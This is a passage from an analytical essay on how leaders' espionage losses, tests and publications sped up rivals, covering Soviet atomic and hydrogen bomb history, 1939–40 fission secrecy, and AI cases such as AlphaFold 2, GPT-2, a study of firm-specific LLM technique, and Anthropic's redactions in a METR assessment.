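Suppose a country needs 48 months to make enough plutonium. If stolen drawings cut its design work from 46 months to 30, the test date does not change, because the designers had to wait for the plutonium anyway. If the drawings cut the design work from 60 months to 30, the test comes only 12 months earlier, because the plutonium still takes 48 months.

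Soviet history fits this argument. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that the find saved a year in building the experimental reactor. Low estimates of the time saved by all the spying are also about a year. Problems later shut down the first production reactor for a year. Fuchs's drawings could not prevent the uranium shortage or the reactor shutdown. The congressional committee itself noted that his special knowledge of production concerned uranium enrichment rather than plutonium.

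Enrichment is also the clearest case in which documents were not enough. Fuchs had given the Soviets 13 papers and a long report on gaseous diffusion, yet they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after their first test. Making a diffusion plant work takes a lot of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not fully convey.

The same delay could support a larger estimate of the spies' effect. If Soviet planners had not known early that the plutonium route led to a working bomb, they might have relied on enrichment and tested nothing before 1951. The spies' information would then have saved about two years, even if the drawings saved no time at the reactors. But Soviet physicists already expected plutonium to be fissile, and the government paid for both routes, which weakens this argument.

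Spontaneous fission provides a better argument. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would probably have discovered the problem only after making some plutonium of their own, and their experimental reactor did not start until the end of 1946. Until then, they might have pursued a gun-type plutonium bomb, which could never work, and so started late on implosion. Designing the bomb could then have taken longer than producing the plutonium. The mistake could plausibly have delayed the project by one or two years, though someone might have spotted it sooner.

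### What the spying figure leaves out

After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Wellerstein explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought secrecy would still delay a rival, who would have to spend money and time reinventing countless industrial tricks. He did not expect it to deny the Soviets a bomb forever.

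Both sides had a point. The news of Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to pay for a bomb, and the stolen designs lowered the cost of building one and the risk that it would fail. Khariton chose to copy a stolen design even though he knew that a bomb could work.

The estimates of one to two years compare what happened with a history in which the Americans still built the bomb but lost no secrets. Call the date of the first Soviet test in that history T(no spies). The acceleration due to the American project is then the sum of two gaps:

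T(abstain) − T(build) = [T(abstain) − T(no spies)] + [T(no spies) − T(build)]

Only the last bracket measures the effect of espionage. If it is one to two years, the Soviets would have tested between August 1950 and August 1951 without their spies. In that scenario, the United States would still have destroyed Hiroshima, and Stalin would still have signed his decree two weeks later. The other bracket covers the effect of the demonstration and of everything the Americans published. None of these estimates includes that effect. If Stalin would otherwise have waited several years before starting a crash program, the total could be well above two years.

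But some of the stolen secrets were British. The MAUD report and Fuchs's first messages came from a British project that was already under way when Roosevelt made his decision. If the United States had abstained, Soviet spies could still have stolen from Britain, as long as Britain continued the project. That would make T(abstain) earlier and the American contribution smaller than it looks.

### Stealing from an AI company

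The theft case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a theft, even a proven one. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

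A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

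His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, the theft did not speed up any rival. Even a rival that did use such files would be in a position like Kurchatov's. The files describe the infrastructure for training a model, but the rival would still have to get the chips, build the data center and do the training.

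Stolen model weights would be far more valuable than a stolen design because they are the finished product, and the thief would not need to repeat the pioneer's training computation. It would be like stealing a working bomb, plutonium included, that anyone could duplicate by copying a file. The time needed to produce the material would no longer protect the pioneer's lead. For that model, the lag would shrink to the time it takes to copy the weights and get them running.

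A thief who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and a great many to serve millions of users. The thief could adapt the model with further training or use it to help with research. But the weights do not include the training data or a record of the methods, so a thief that could not have trained the model might still be unable to train the next one. Fuchs's drawings, by contrast, gave the Soviet Union a bomb design but no bomb. Once its reactors worked, it could use the design to build as many bombs as its plutonium allowed.

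## The hydrogen bomb: what if the United States had held back?

The American government seriously considered not building the hydrogen bomb. Its scientific advisers recommended holding back in October 1949, and President Truman overruled them three months later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York worked out, date by date, what would probably have happened if Truman had taken their advice. York had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and knew the American side well, but he could not see the Soviet records. Enough of those records have since been opened to check much of his reasoning.

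### The advice and the reply

After the first Soviet fission test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, called a special meeting of its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The eight members who attended thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all of them advised against making that effort.

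The committee asked for more fission bombs, including some for battlefield use, and supported small-scale fusion experiments. It opposed only the Super, a hydrogen bomb whose destructive power had no limit in principle. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They wrote that mankind would be better off "not to have a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon" until world opinion had changed. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge. They argued that even without inspectors, another country's test would very probably be detectable.

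Supporters of the bomb, led by the physicist Edward Teller, replied that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was only a matter of time, so holding back would at best mean choosing to become a second-class power. The committee had anticipated this argument and answered that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used the weapon, the large American stock of fission bombs could do comparable damage in return. Both sides accepted that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb but disagreed about how much that would matter.

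On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither the American nor the Soviet government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

### Three worlds

York assumes that the United States takes the committee's advice and the Soviet Union ignores its example. In both of his alternative worlds, Soviet work follows its actual course until August 1953, when the Americans learn from a Soviet test of about 400 kilotons (400,000 tons of TNT) that their rival is using fusion. The Americans respond with a crash program. The two worlds differ only in when the Soviets test a multi-stage bomb, a design whose power has almost no upper limit.

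| Event | Actual world | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First large American multi-stage test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet 400-kiloton test | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First Soviet multi-stage test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

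The American test of November 1952, code-named Mike, released about 10 megatons, a thousand times the energy of the first atomic bombs. Truman's program had taken a little under three years to produce it. If the program had started in August 1953 and taken as long, a similar test would have come in April 1956. York thinks September 1955 was possible, because a program that started in 1953 would have had better computers, more theory to build on, results from the small fusion experiments, and broader political support.

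In the worst plausible case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other. York considers this tolerable because going from a prototype to a large number of weapons takes years and the United States had more production capacity. The United States would also have had its 500-kiloton fission bomb, which was probably more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. In the most probable case, the Americans would still have led by between nine months and a little over three years. York gives much less than an even chance to a better outcome, in which the work would have gone slowly enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously than their predecessors, to deal with the weapon by agreement.

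The Soviets actually lagged the Americans by three years. The American program sped up the Soviet one by roughly one to three years if York's most probable alternative is right, and not at all if his worst plausible one is. In both alternatives, the United States only postpones the bomb and still tests one in 1955 or 1956, and York expects that test to show the Soviets that a better method exists. His figure therefore estimates the effect of an American delay of about three years. By the same reasoning, the Soviet bomb would have come even later if the United States had never tested one.

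### What Fuchs gave away

Many Americans believed that Fuchs had given away the hydrogen bomb as well as the fission bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, disagreed. For *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) obtained part of a secret memorandum that Bethe wrote in May 1952. Bethe reported that calculations made in 1950 had shown that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been ..." Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, so Bethe argued that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information would have failed in the same way, and that the United States could only be happy about the wasted effort.

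Teller replied that the design that worked, which he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam conceived in early 1951, was closer to the 1946 ideas than Bethe claimed.

Soviet records support Bethe on the outcome. Soviet physicists worked on their own version of the failed American design until early 1954, without success. But Fuchs had passed on more than Bethe knew. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* describes documents that Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London in March 1948, which included an idea that later became central to the successful design. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, confirmed this at a conference in 1996. The Soviets kept the idea as a backup and never analyzed it, just as the Americans overlooked its importance until 1951.

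Fuchs's information sent one Soviet team down a dead end, but Soviet leaders also took it as a sign that the Americans were making major advances. So in June 1948 the government ordered a feasibility study and set up a second team of theorists. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, then 27, thought of a different kind of bomb within a few months. His idea became the Soviet device of August 1953.

### The Soviet order to build

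German Goncharov worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later drew on a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars. His chronology undermines the assumption that Soviet work would have gone ahead unchanged until August 1953.

The June 1948 orders were only for a study. A year later a conference drew up recommendations for the next stage, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until January 31, 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. The Soviet committee in charge discussed the project within four days. On February 26, the Council of Ministers ordered its scientists to build the bomb, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*.

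Truman's announcement very likely triggered that order, but the Soviets would probably have made the decision within the next year or two even if he had said nothing. They had spent much of 1949 getting their first fission bomb to work, but they already had a research plan for fusion, and in December they assigned more theorists to it. In York's alternative worlds, though, Moscow would have heard the opposite announcement, because the committee wanted the government to make its decision public. Beria was habitually suspicious and might not have believed it. Any delay in the Soviet order would have pushed back the 1953 test and probably the 1955 test. York seems to have underestimated how much American choices mattered on this point.

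### Knowing that a better design existed

York gives two reasons why the Soviets would have needed longer without an American test to learn from. The first is that they would have lacked the stimulus of knowing, from the Mike test, that somebody had found a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb.

Mike did add urgency to the Soviet project. A month after the test, Beria wrote that the project must "marshal every effort", but he was referring to the bomb that Soviet scientists were already building. In November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a larger version of that bomb, which turned out to have little promise and distracted the theorists. Official policy gave no sign that Moscow had learned of a better method from the test. Some of the theorists had begun looking at two-stage designs in 1952, before Mike.

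Goncharov attributes the change to a later American test, Bravo, on March 1, 1954. It released 15 megatons, nearly 40 times as much as the Soviet device. By then the Soviets had abandoned the old American design and were losing hope of enlarging their own. In his account, Bravo finally made it clear that an effective method existed and that the Americans had it. Neither method the Soviets had been pursuing could have produced such an explosion, so a two-stage bomb was the only remaining possibility. They found the missing idea in March and April.

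That would be an unusually clear case of a rival moving faster because it knew something was feasible. The Soviets learned nothing about how the American bomb worked, but they could rule out alternatives and concentrate on what remained. Goncharov was working in Sakharov's group that spring, so he was well placed to know, though no document from those weeks records how the idea arose.

Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* objects that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed the gap in power in 1954. That may be too strong, because at least one influential person, the physicist Viktor Davidenko, probably knew how far behind the Soviet device was. Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), in *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, cite a calculation of his that assumed 17 megatons for an American bomb, apparently Mike.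 The Soviets relied on this calculation in preparing to collect fallout in the spring of 1954. Davidenko had been pressing his colleagues since 1952 to work on a two-stage bomb.

### The fallout dispute

York's second reason is that the Americans may have given away technical information in the fallout. An explosion in the open air scatters debris around the world, and chemists who collect it can work out something about the bomb. York thought the Soviets might well have learned how to proceed from a careful analysis of Mike's debris. In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, he added that Kurchatov took a special interest in American fallout.

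Hirsch and Mathews centered their article on the possibility that debris from the Mike test helped the Soviets. Bethe told them that the debris could "definitely" have helped a competent group reach the key idea. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to absorb the information and build a bomb, which was the time between Mike and their test of November 1955. Some officials had worried in advance that the test would help the Soviets. Vannevar Bush, who had urged the Secretary of State to postpone it, testified in 1954 that he was sure it had, because the Americans had learned a good deal about the first Soviet fission bomb from its debris. Bethe thought the Soviets had probably done the same with Mike, but admitted he could not prove it.

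Bethe did have a precedent, because British scientists told him in 1960 that they had discovered the secret by analyzing debris from the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had collected the debris and shared it with Britain to get a second opinion. If he remembered the conversation correctly, fallout can give a follower the decisive clue, though the British received good samples from an ally.

The Soviets had nothing comparable from Mike. Kurchatov and colleagues describe their study of the American tests of March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive one in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had captured some of Mike's debris only in March 1953, months after the explosion, when it had spread through the whole atmosphere. After Bravo, flights over Soviet territory detected no increase in radioactivity until March 20, 1954, and the Soviets typically analyzed debris about 20 days after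 an explosion. The new idea emerged in March and April, so any findings from Bravo could have reached the theorists only near the end of their search, if they arrived in time at all.

Soviet participants rejected the idea that they owed the hydrogen bomb to outsiders. Khariton, who still ran the weapons laboratory, insisted that it was a Soviet achievement. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his denial is more credible because he admitted that the first Soviet fission bomb was a copy. In 1991 a Russian physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article, hoping that the bomb's designers would respond. Five years later, Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) gave their own history in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Goncharov's account of the discovery does not mention fallout, and Holloway takes his evidence to show that Soviet designers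 learned nothing of interest from Mike.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that even when the Soviets had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether the American bombs worked on the same principle. This is the most persuasive evidence that they had not found the principle in American debris, because finding it there would have removed that doubt.

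### How hard was the idea to find?

Much of the disagreement is about whether the Soviets could easily have found the key idea alone. Bethe thought finding it took luck. In his 1952 memorandum, he attributed the American breakthrough to "a series of accidents" and wrote that a similar Soviet course would be "a most remarkable coincidence." If he was right, the Soviet success in 1954 suggests outside help, without which the Soviets could plausibly have taken much longer.

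Wellerstein and Geist argue that Soviet physicists arrived at a two-stage bomb by building on their own 1953 device as they tried to overcome its main limit, which was that they could not scale it up indefinitely. American experts have often dismissed the device as a dead end because of that limit. Wellerstein and Geist's main evidence is a memo by Sakharov and Zeldovich that outlined a two-stage bomb on January 14, 1954, more than six weeks before Bravo. Goncharov cites the same memo to point out that it still lacked the idea that made the bomb practical.

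Both readings are compatible with the dates. The Soviets had most of the concept before the Bravo test and the rest within two months after it. Scientific American gives three explanations for the last step. Goncharov believed that Fuchs's neglected 1948 report resurfaced in 1954. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspected another spy. The article favors the explanation that Sakharov, who apparently never saw Fuchs's report, had the idea himself, and suggests that Zeldovich recognized it from the report when Sakharov explained it. Wellerstein and Geist doubt the spy theory because the security services would surely have claimed credit, if only to discredit Sakharov after he became a dissident.

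If the Soviets were already close in January 1954, a delay until 1957 or 1958 seems long. Without the Bravo test, they might have needed only several more months. But they already had a version of the missing idea in 1948 and hadn't seen its value, so even if they were close, they might not have found it soon.

Bethe's argument about luck also casts doubt on the American half of the table. One of the accidents he cites was a feature of a 1951 experiment that the Americans had added to their test series in response to the first Soviet bomb. If Truman had followed the committee's advice, that experiment might never have happened. If the Americans had then started a crash program in late 1953, they could not have counted on making the same breakthrough on schedule, so the worst plausible world might have been worse for the United States than York allows.

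### Britain, France and China

Three more countries built hydrogen bombs after the United States and the Soviet Union showed that it was possible. If knowing this largely determined how long the work took, all three should have built theirs quickly.

| Country | First fission test | First multi-stage test of a megaton or more | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
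| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

China needed less than half the time the United States had taken. France needed more, although three countries had succeeded before it tested a fission bomb. Bethe suggested to Hirsch and Mathews that France had lacked good fallout samples, because it collected debris on the ground and the Americans gave it none. He called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution." The intervals also depend on when each government made the hydrogen bomb a priority, so they are a rough measure of difficulty. Still, France and China both knew that the weapon worked, so that knowledge cannot explain why France took three times as long as China.

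The surviving part of York's case is the claim that American choices brought the Soviet bomb forward. The evidence is now strongest for Truman's announcement, which York did not count, and reasonable for Bravo. It is weak for Mike, and the fallout argument has little support left. York's estimate of a delay to 1957 or 1958 is possible, but the memo of January 1954 points to a shorter delay and the timing of the Soviet order in February 1950 points to a longer one. His argument that the United States could have safely waited holds up better, because it rests mainly on the American stock of fission bombs rather than on how the Soviets made their discovery. Teller's side was probably right that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, but the timing depended partly on what the Americans did.

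## Published methods and attempts to withhold them

Pioneers also help their rivals by publishing what they found. In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop the publication of research on nuclear fission, before any government had asked them to. They failed that spring but largely succeeded a year later, so historians can compare what rivals learned from the published results with what they missed once results were withheld.

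### What a paper saves its readers

Suppose ten methods look equally promising, each takes two months to try, and only one works. A follower that tries them in random order needs 5.5 trials on average, or 11 months. A paper that narrows the ten to three cuts the average to two trials, or four months. If the paper names the right method, the follower needs only two months. Reports of failure also help, because each one removes a candidate. Followers may also need special instruments or software before they can try anything, but they don't have to build these themselves if the pioneer releases its own.

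How much followers save depends on how much the pioneer releases. A full recipe contains enough detail for a competent team to repeat the work. A partial description gives the result and the main ideas, but the reader has to rediscover the rest. Followers can use a released artifact, such as a program's code or a model's weights, without knowing how to make it.

Before the war, rival physicists took the exchange of published results for granted. In the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*, a member of the French fission team recalls that his group and Enrico Fermi's group in New York worked in parallel and used each other's results, in what he calls "a kind of collaboration by publication."

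### Szilard's campaign of 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, when almost no one else was thinking about them. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempts to keep them secret. By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, but not whether each split released enough new neutrons for a chain reaction. Only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the experiment that could settle this.

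On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He presented the letter as background to a cable that might follow, but none did. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. In March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

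Fermi's group had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing its papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, the figure that mattered. He also thought Joliot would have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their papers, because they could read his results without revealing their own.

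On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, although he doubted it could work.

Joliot refused, for reasons his colleagues later gave Weart and other interviewers. He believed in open science. His team doubted that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. They feared that if others published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, and they expected copies passing among four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history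 of the bomb project, gives a weaker explanation, suggesting that he refused because one American letter had already appeared in print. Joliot's cable did complain of a press report about fission work in Washington, but that work concerned a harmless side effect.

On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

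He thinks the campaign came "within an inch of success", which may overstate it. The experiment took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, so withholding the Paris and New York results would have delayed other countries somewhat. But physicists elsewhere could work out why the number mattered, and Szilard's pact did not include the Germans or the Soviets. The Soviets used the open literature, and in February 1941 the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) proposed military work on atomic energy and based its case on recent papers, most of them from abroad.

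### The results that stayed secret in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and kept pressing others to withhold theirs. Two of the results he helped to suppress were important.

One withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium, and carbon works as one only if it absorbs hardly any neutrons. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure quiet, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to withhold it. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got a value that was much too high,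 and gave up on carbon in favor of heavy water, which they never got enough of. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first.

The other result was a prediction by Louis Turner of Princeton, who sent Szilard a paper in May 1940 arguing that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, but in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process and had not seen the connection with fission.

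That letter drew protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would pass sensitive papers only to a few workers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit, which dealt with the fear of losing credit that had worried Joliot's team. Within a few weeks American fission research was under complete censorship, run by physicists without government involvement. The Berkeley group that discovered plutonium that winter wrote two letters about it for the *Physical Review*. According to Bernstein in *Secrets*, the journal printed the findings only after the war.

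Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though this is hard to assess because the German project also lacked money and urgency. Still, the figure is a good example of a fact worth hiding. Few groups had made the difficult measurement, and the Germans had no reason to repeat it once they trusted their own wrong answer, but a published American value would have given them a reason to check.

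The secrecy also misled allies. Joliot's colleagues, still committed to heavy water, escaped to England when France fell, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Flerov read into the silence

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who, according to the Nuclear Museum, discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. In 1942, as a Red Army lieutenant, he came across some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he noticed they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

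Other Soviet scientists drew the same lesson when the Americans did not respond to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov, said this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a passage from Herbert York's *The Advisors* that JF Ptak Science Books quotes.

It is less clear that Flerov's letter led Stalin to act. The Soviet government already had the MAUD report, which was much stronger evidence of a Western project than the absence of articles. According to an editors' note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin's small wartime program.

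A rival without spies would have learned only that somebody was hiding something about fission, not the carbon figure or Turner's route to plutonium. Secrecy therefore revealed that the project existed but still protected its findings. Revealing the project's existence to a rival as well informed as the Soviet Union did the Americans little harm. Breit's committee did let harmless papers through, but evidently too few to disguise the gap in publications.

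### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published a book-length report on how it had made the bomb. General Groves had commissioned it from the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to Bernstein, Groves realized that the project would need to account for the vast sums it had spent.

Some critics at once accused the government of giving away the secret of the bomb. The report was only a partial description, which discussed at length the enterprise needed to make plutonium but did not mention implosion. Bernstein thinks its real revelation was how hard the material is to produce.

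The Smyth Report's omission of implosion made little difference to the Soviets, because Klaus Fuchs had already described the method to them. The rest of the report may have been more useful to them than Groves expected, because it covered plutonium production, which Fuchs knew less about than uranium enrichment.

Soviet officials had the report translated, and a Russian edition came out in 1946. Project staff could read it freely, unlike the spies' material. It is hard to say how many months the report saved, because some of its contents would also have reached the Soviets through the spies.

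American scientists were meanwhile arguing about how much should stay secret. Many held that any time gained through secrecy would come with serious harm to American scientific productivity, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. That autumn, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar during the war and had no duty of secrecy to the bomb project, began trying to work out the technical details for themselves.

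### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-2

Two episodes from the history of AI show how far a partial description can take a follower. Both concern systems that are now old.

In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. DeepMind outlined the main ideas in a conference talk but did not release its code or a full paper at the time. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used that outline and its own earlier work to build a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The TM-score measures how well a predicted shape matches the real one, on a scale up to 100. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2.

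The outline and seven months of work by a strong team were enough to get most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2. It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the outline, because Baker's group had also done well at CASP14 and would have kept improving its methods. In July 2021 DeepMind published the full method and the code, so other laboratories could run AlphaFold 2 itself instead of having to build something equivalent.

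OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper on the model's design and on how it had collected the training text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already released their own model of the same size in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

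The staged release thus kept models of that size out of general circulation for about six months. It also brought GPT-2 far more attention than an ordinary research paper gets, as newspapers reported that a company had built a text generator too dangerous to release. Since OpenAI had published most of the method, anyone drawn in by the headlines could learn roughly how to build such a model. Withholding the weights delayed people who could not afford to train one, but it was only a modest obstacle for those who could.

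### How much of a model's performance is secret technique?

Leading AI companies now publish much less about their methods. Whether that protects them depends on how much of their lead comes from methods in the first place. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to measure this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compare the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fit an equation of this form:

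log-odds of score = constant + b × log(training compute) + period effect + firm effect + remainder

The period effect captures algorithmic improvements that reach the whole field over time. The firm effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

| Source of differences between models | Share explained |
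|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% across all models, 45% among major developers |
| Shared algorithmic progress | 3–10%, depending on the sample |
| Firm-specific technique | 14–34%, depending on the sample |
| Specific to the model | 32–47%, depending on the sample |

An effect also converts to a compute factor, 10^(effect/b), which is the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount. The estimate of b is 0.789 and Microsoft's firm effect is 1.407, so a small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score. For the Chinese company DeepSeek, the factor is 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to a factor of 7.5.

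These factors are large, but compute grew far more. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. A rival with the leader's methods but not its chips would still have been well behind the best model. Methods did more for developers with lower performance targets. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, and shared and firm-specific techniques contributed about equally to the drop.

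Publication may matter more than the small share for shared progress suggests, because the study explains only differences between models. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an idea that everyone uses cannot explain why one model outperforms another. If Google had kept the design secret, the study would have measured its benefit as a firm effect, perhaps a very large one.

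The firm effect also reflects more than secrets. It includes good data, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, and a company's advantage may come from published techniques that others have not adopted. The estimates are weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's firm effect is estimated at a factor of about ten, but so imprecisely that its true advantage over small developers could be zero. This is partly because the large companies do not disclose their training compute, so the study relies on outside estimates for some of their models. Its main results hold when those models are excluded.

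The study leaves out reasoning models, which do much of their computing while they answer, and its data end in March 2025. It therefore cannot show how much the techniques behind the current leaders matter.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic evidently thinks some of its information would help rivals a good deal. In autumn 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

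If that is right, it bears on the no-difference claim. Amodei could keep secrets and still consistently hold that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast", since rivals might be nearly as fast without those secrets. But a company that redacts its findings for this reason accepts that they could help a rival build powerful AI sooner, and so that its work would make a difference if they leaked. The reason may also be partly commercial. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the information is highly commercially sensitive as well as potentially useful to other developers (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a given redaction.

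Despite the redactions, METR was free to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. This gave rivals evidence of feasibility, as Hiroshima did for Stalin. A competitor that doubted whether AI could speed up its research now has a reason to spend more on trying. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could not discuss, which is a more specific hint than Flerov got from his journals.

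The redactions limit outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take one of the most alarming findings on trust. A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgment. The science of these risks is young, and auditors have no settled methods to apply.

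Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to their conclusions. However, that report dealt with the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, whereas information about the speed of a company's research is much closer to a trade secret.

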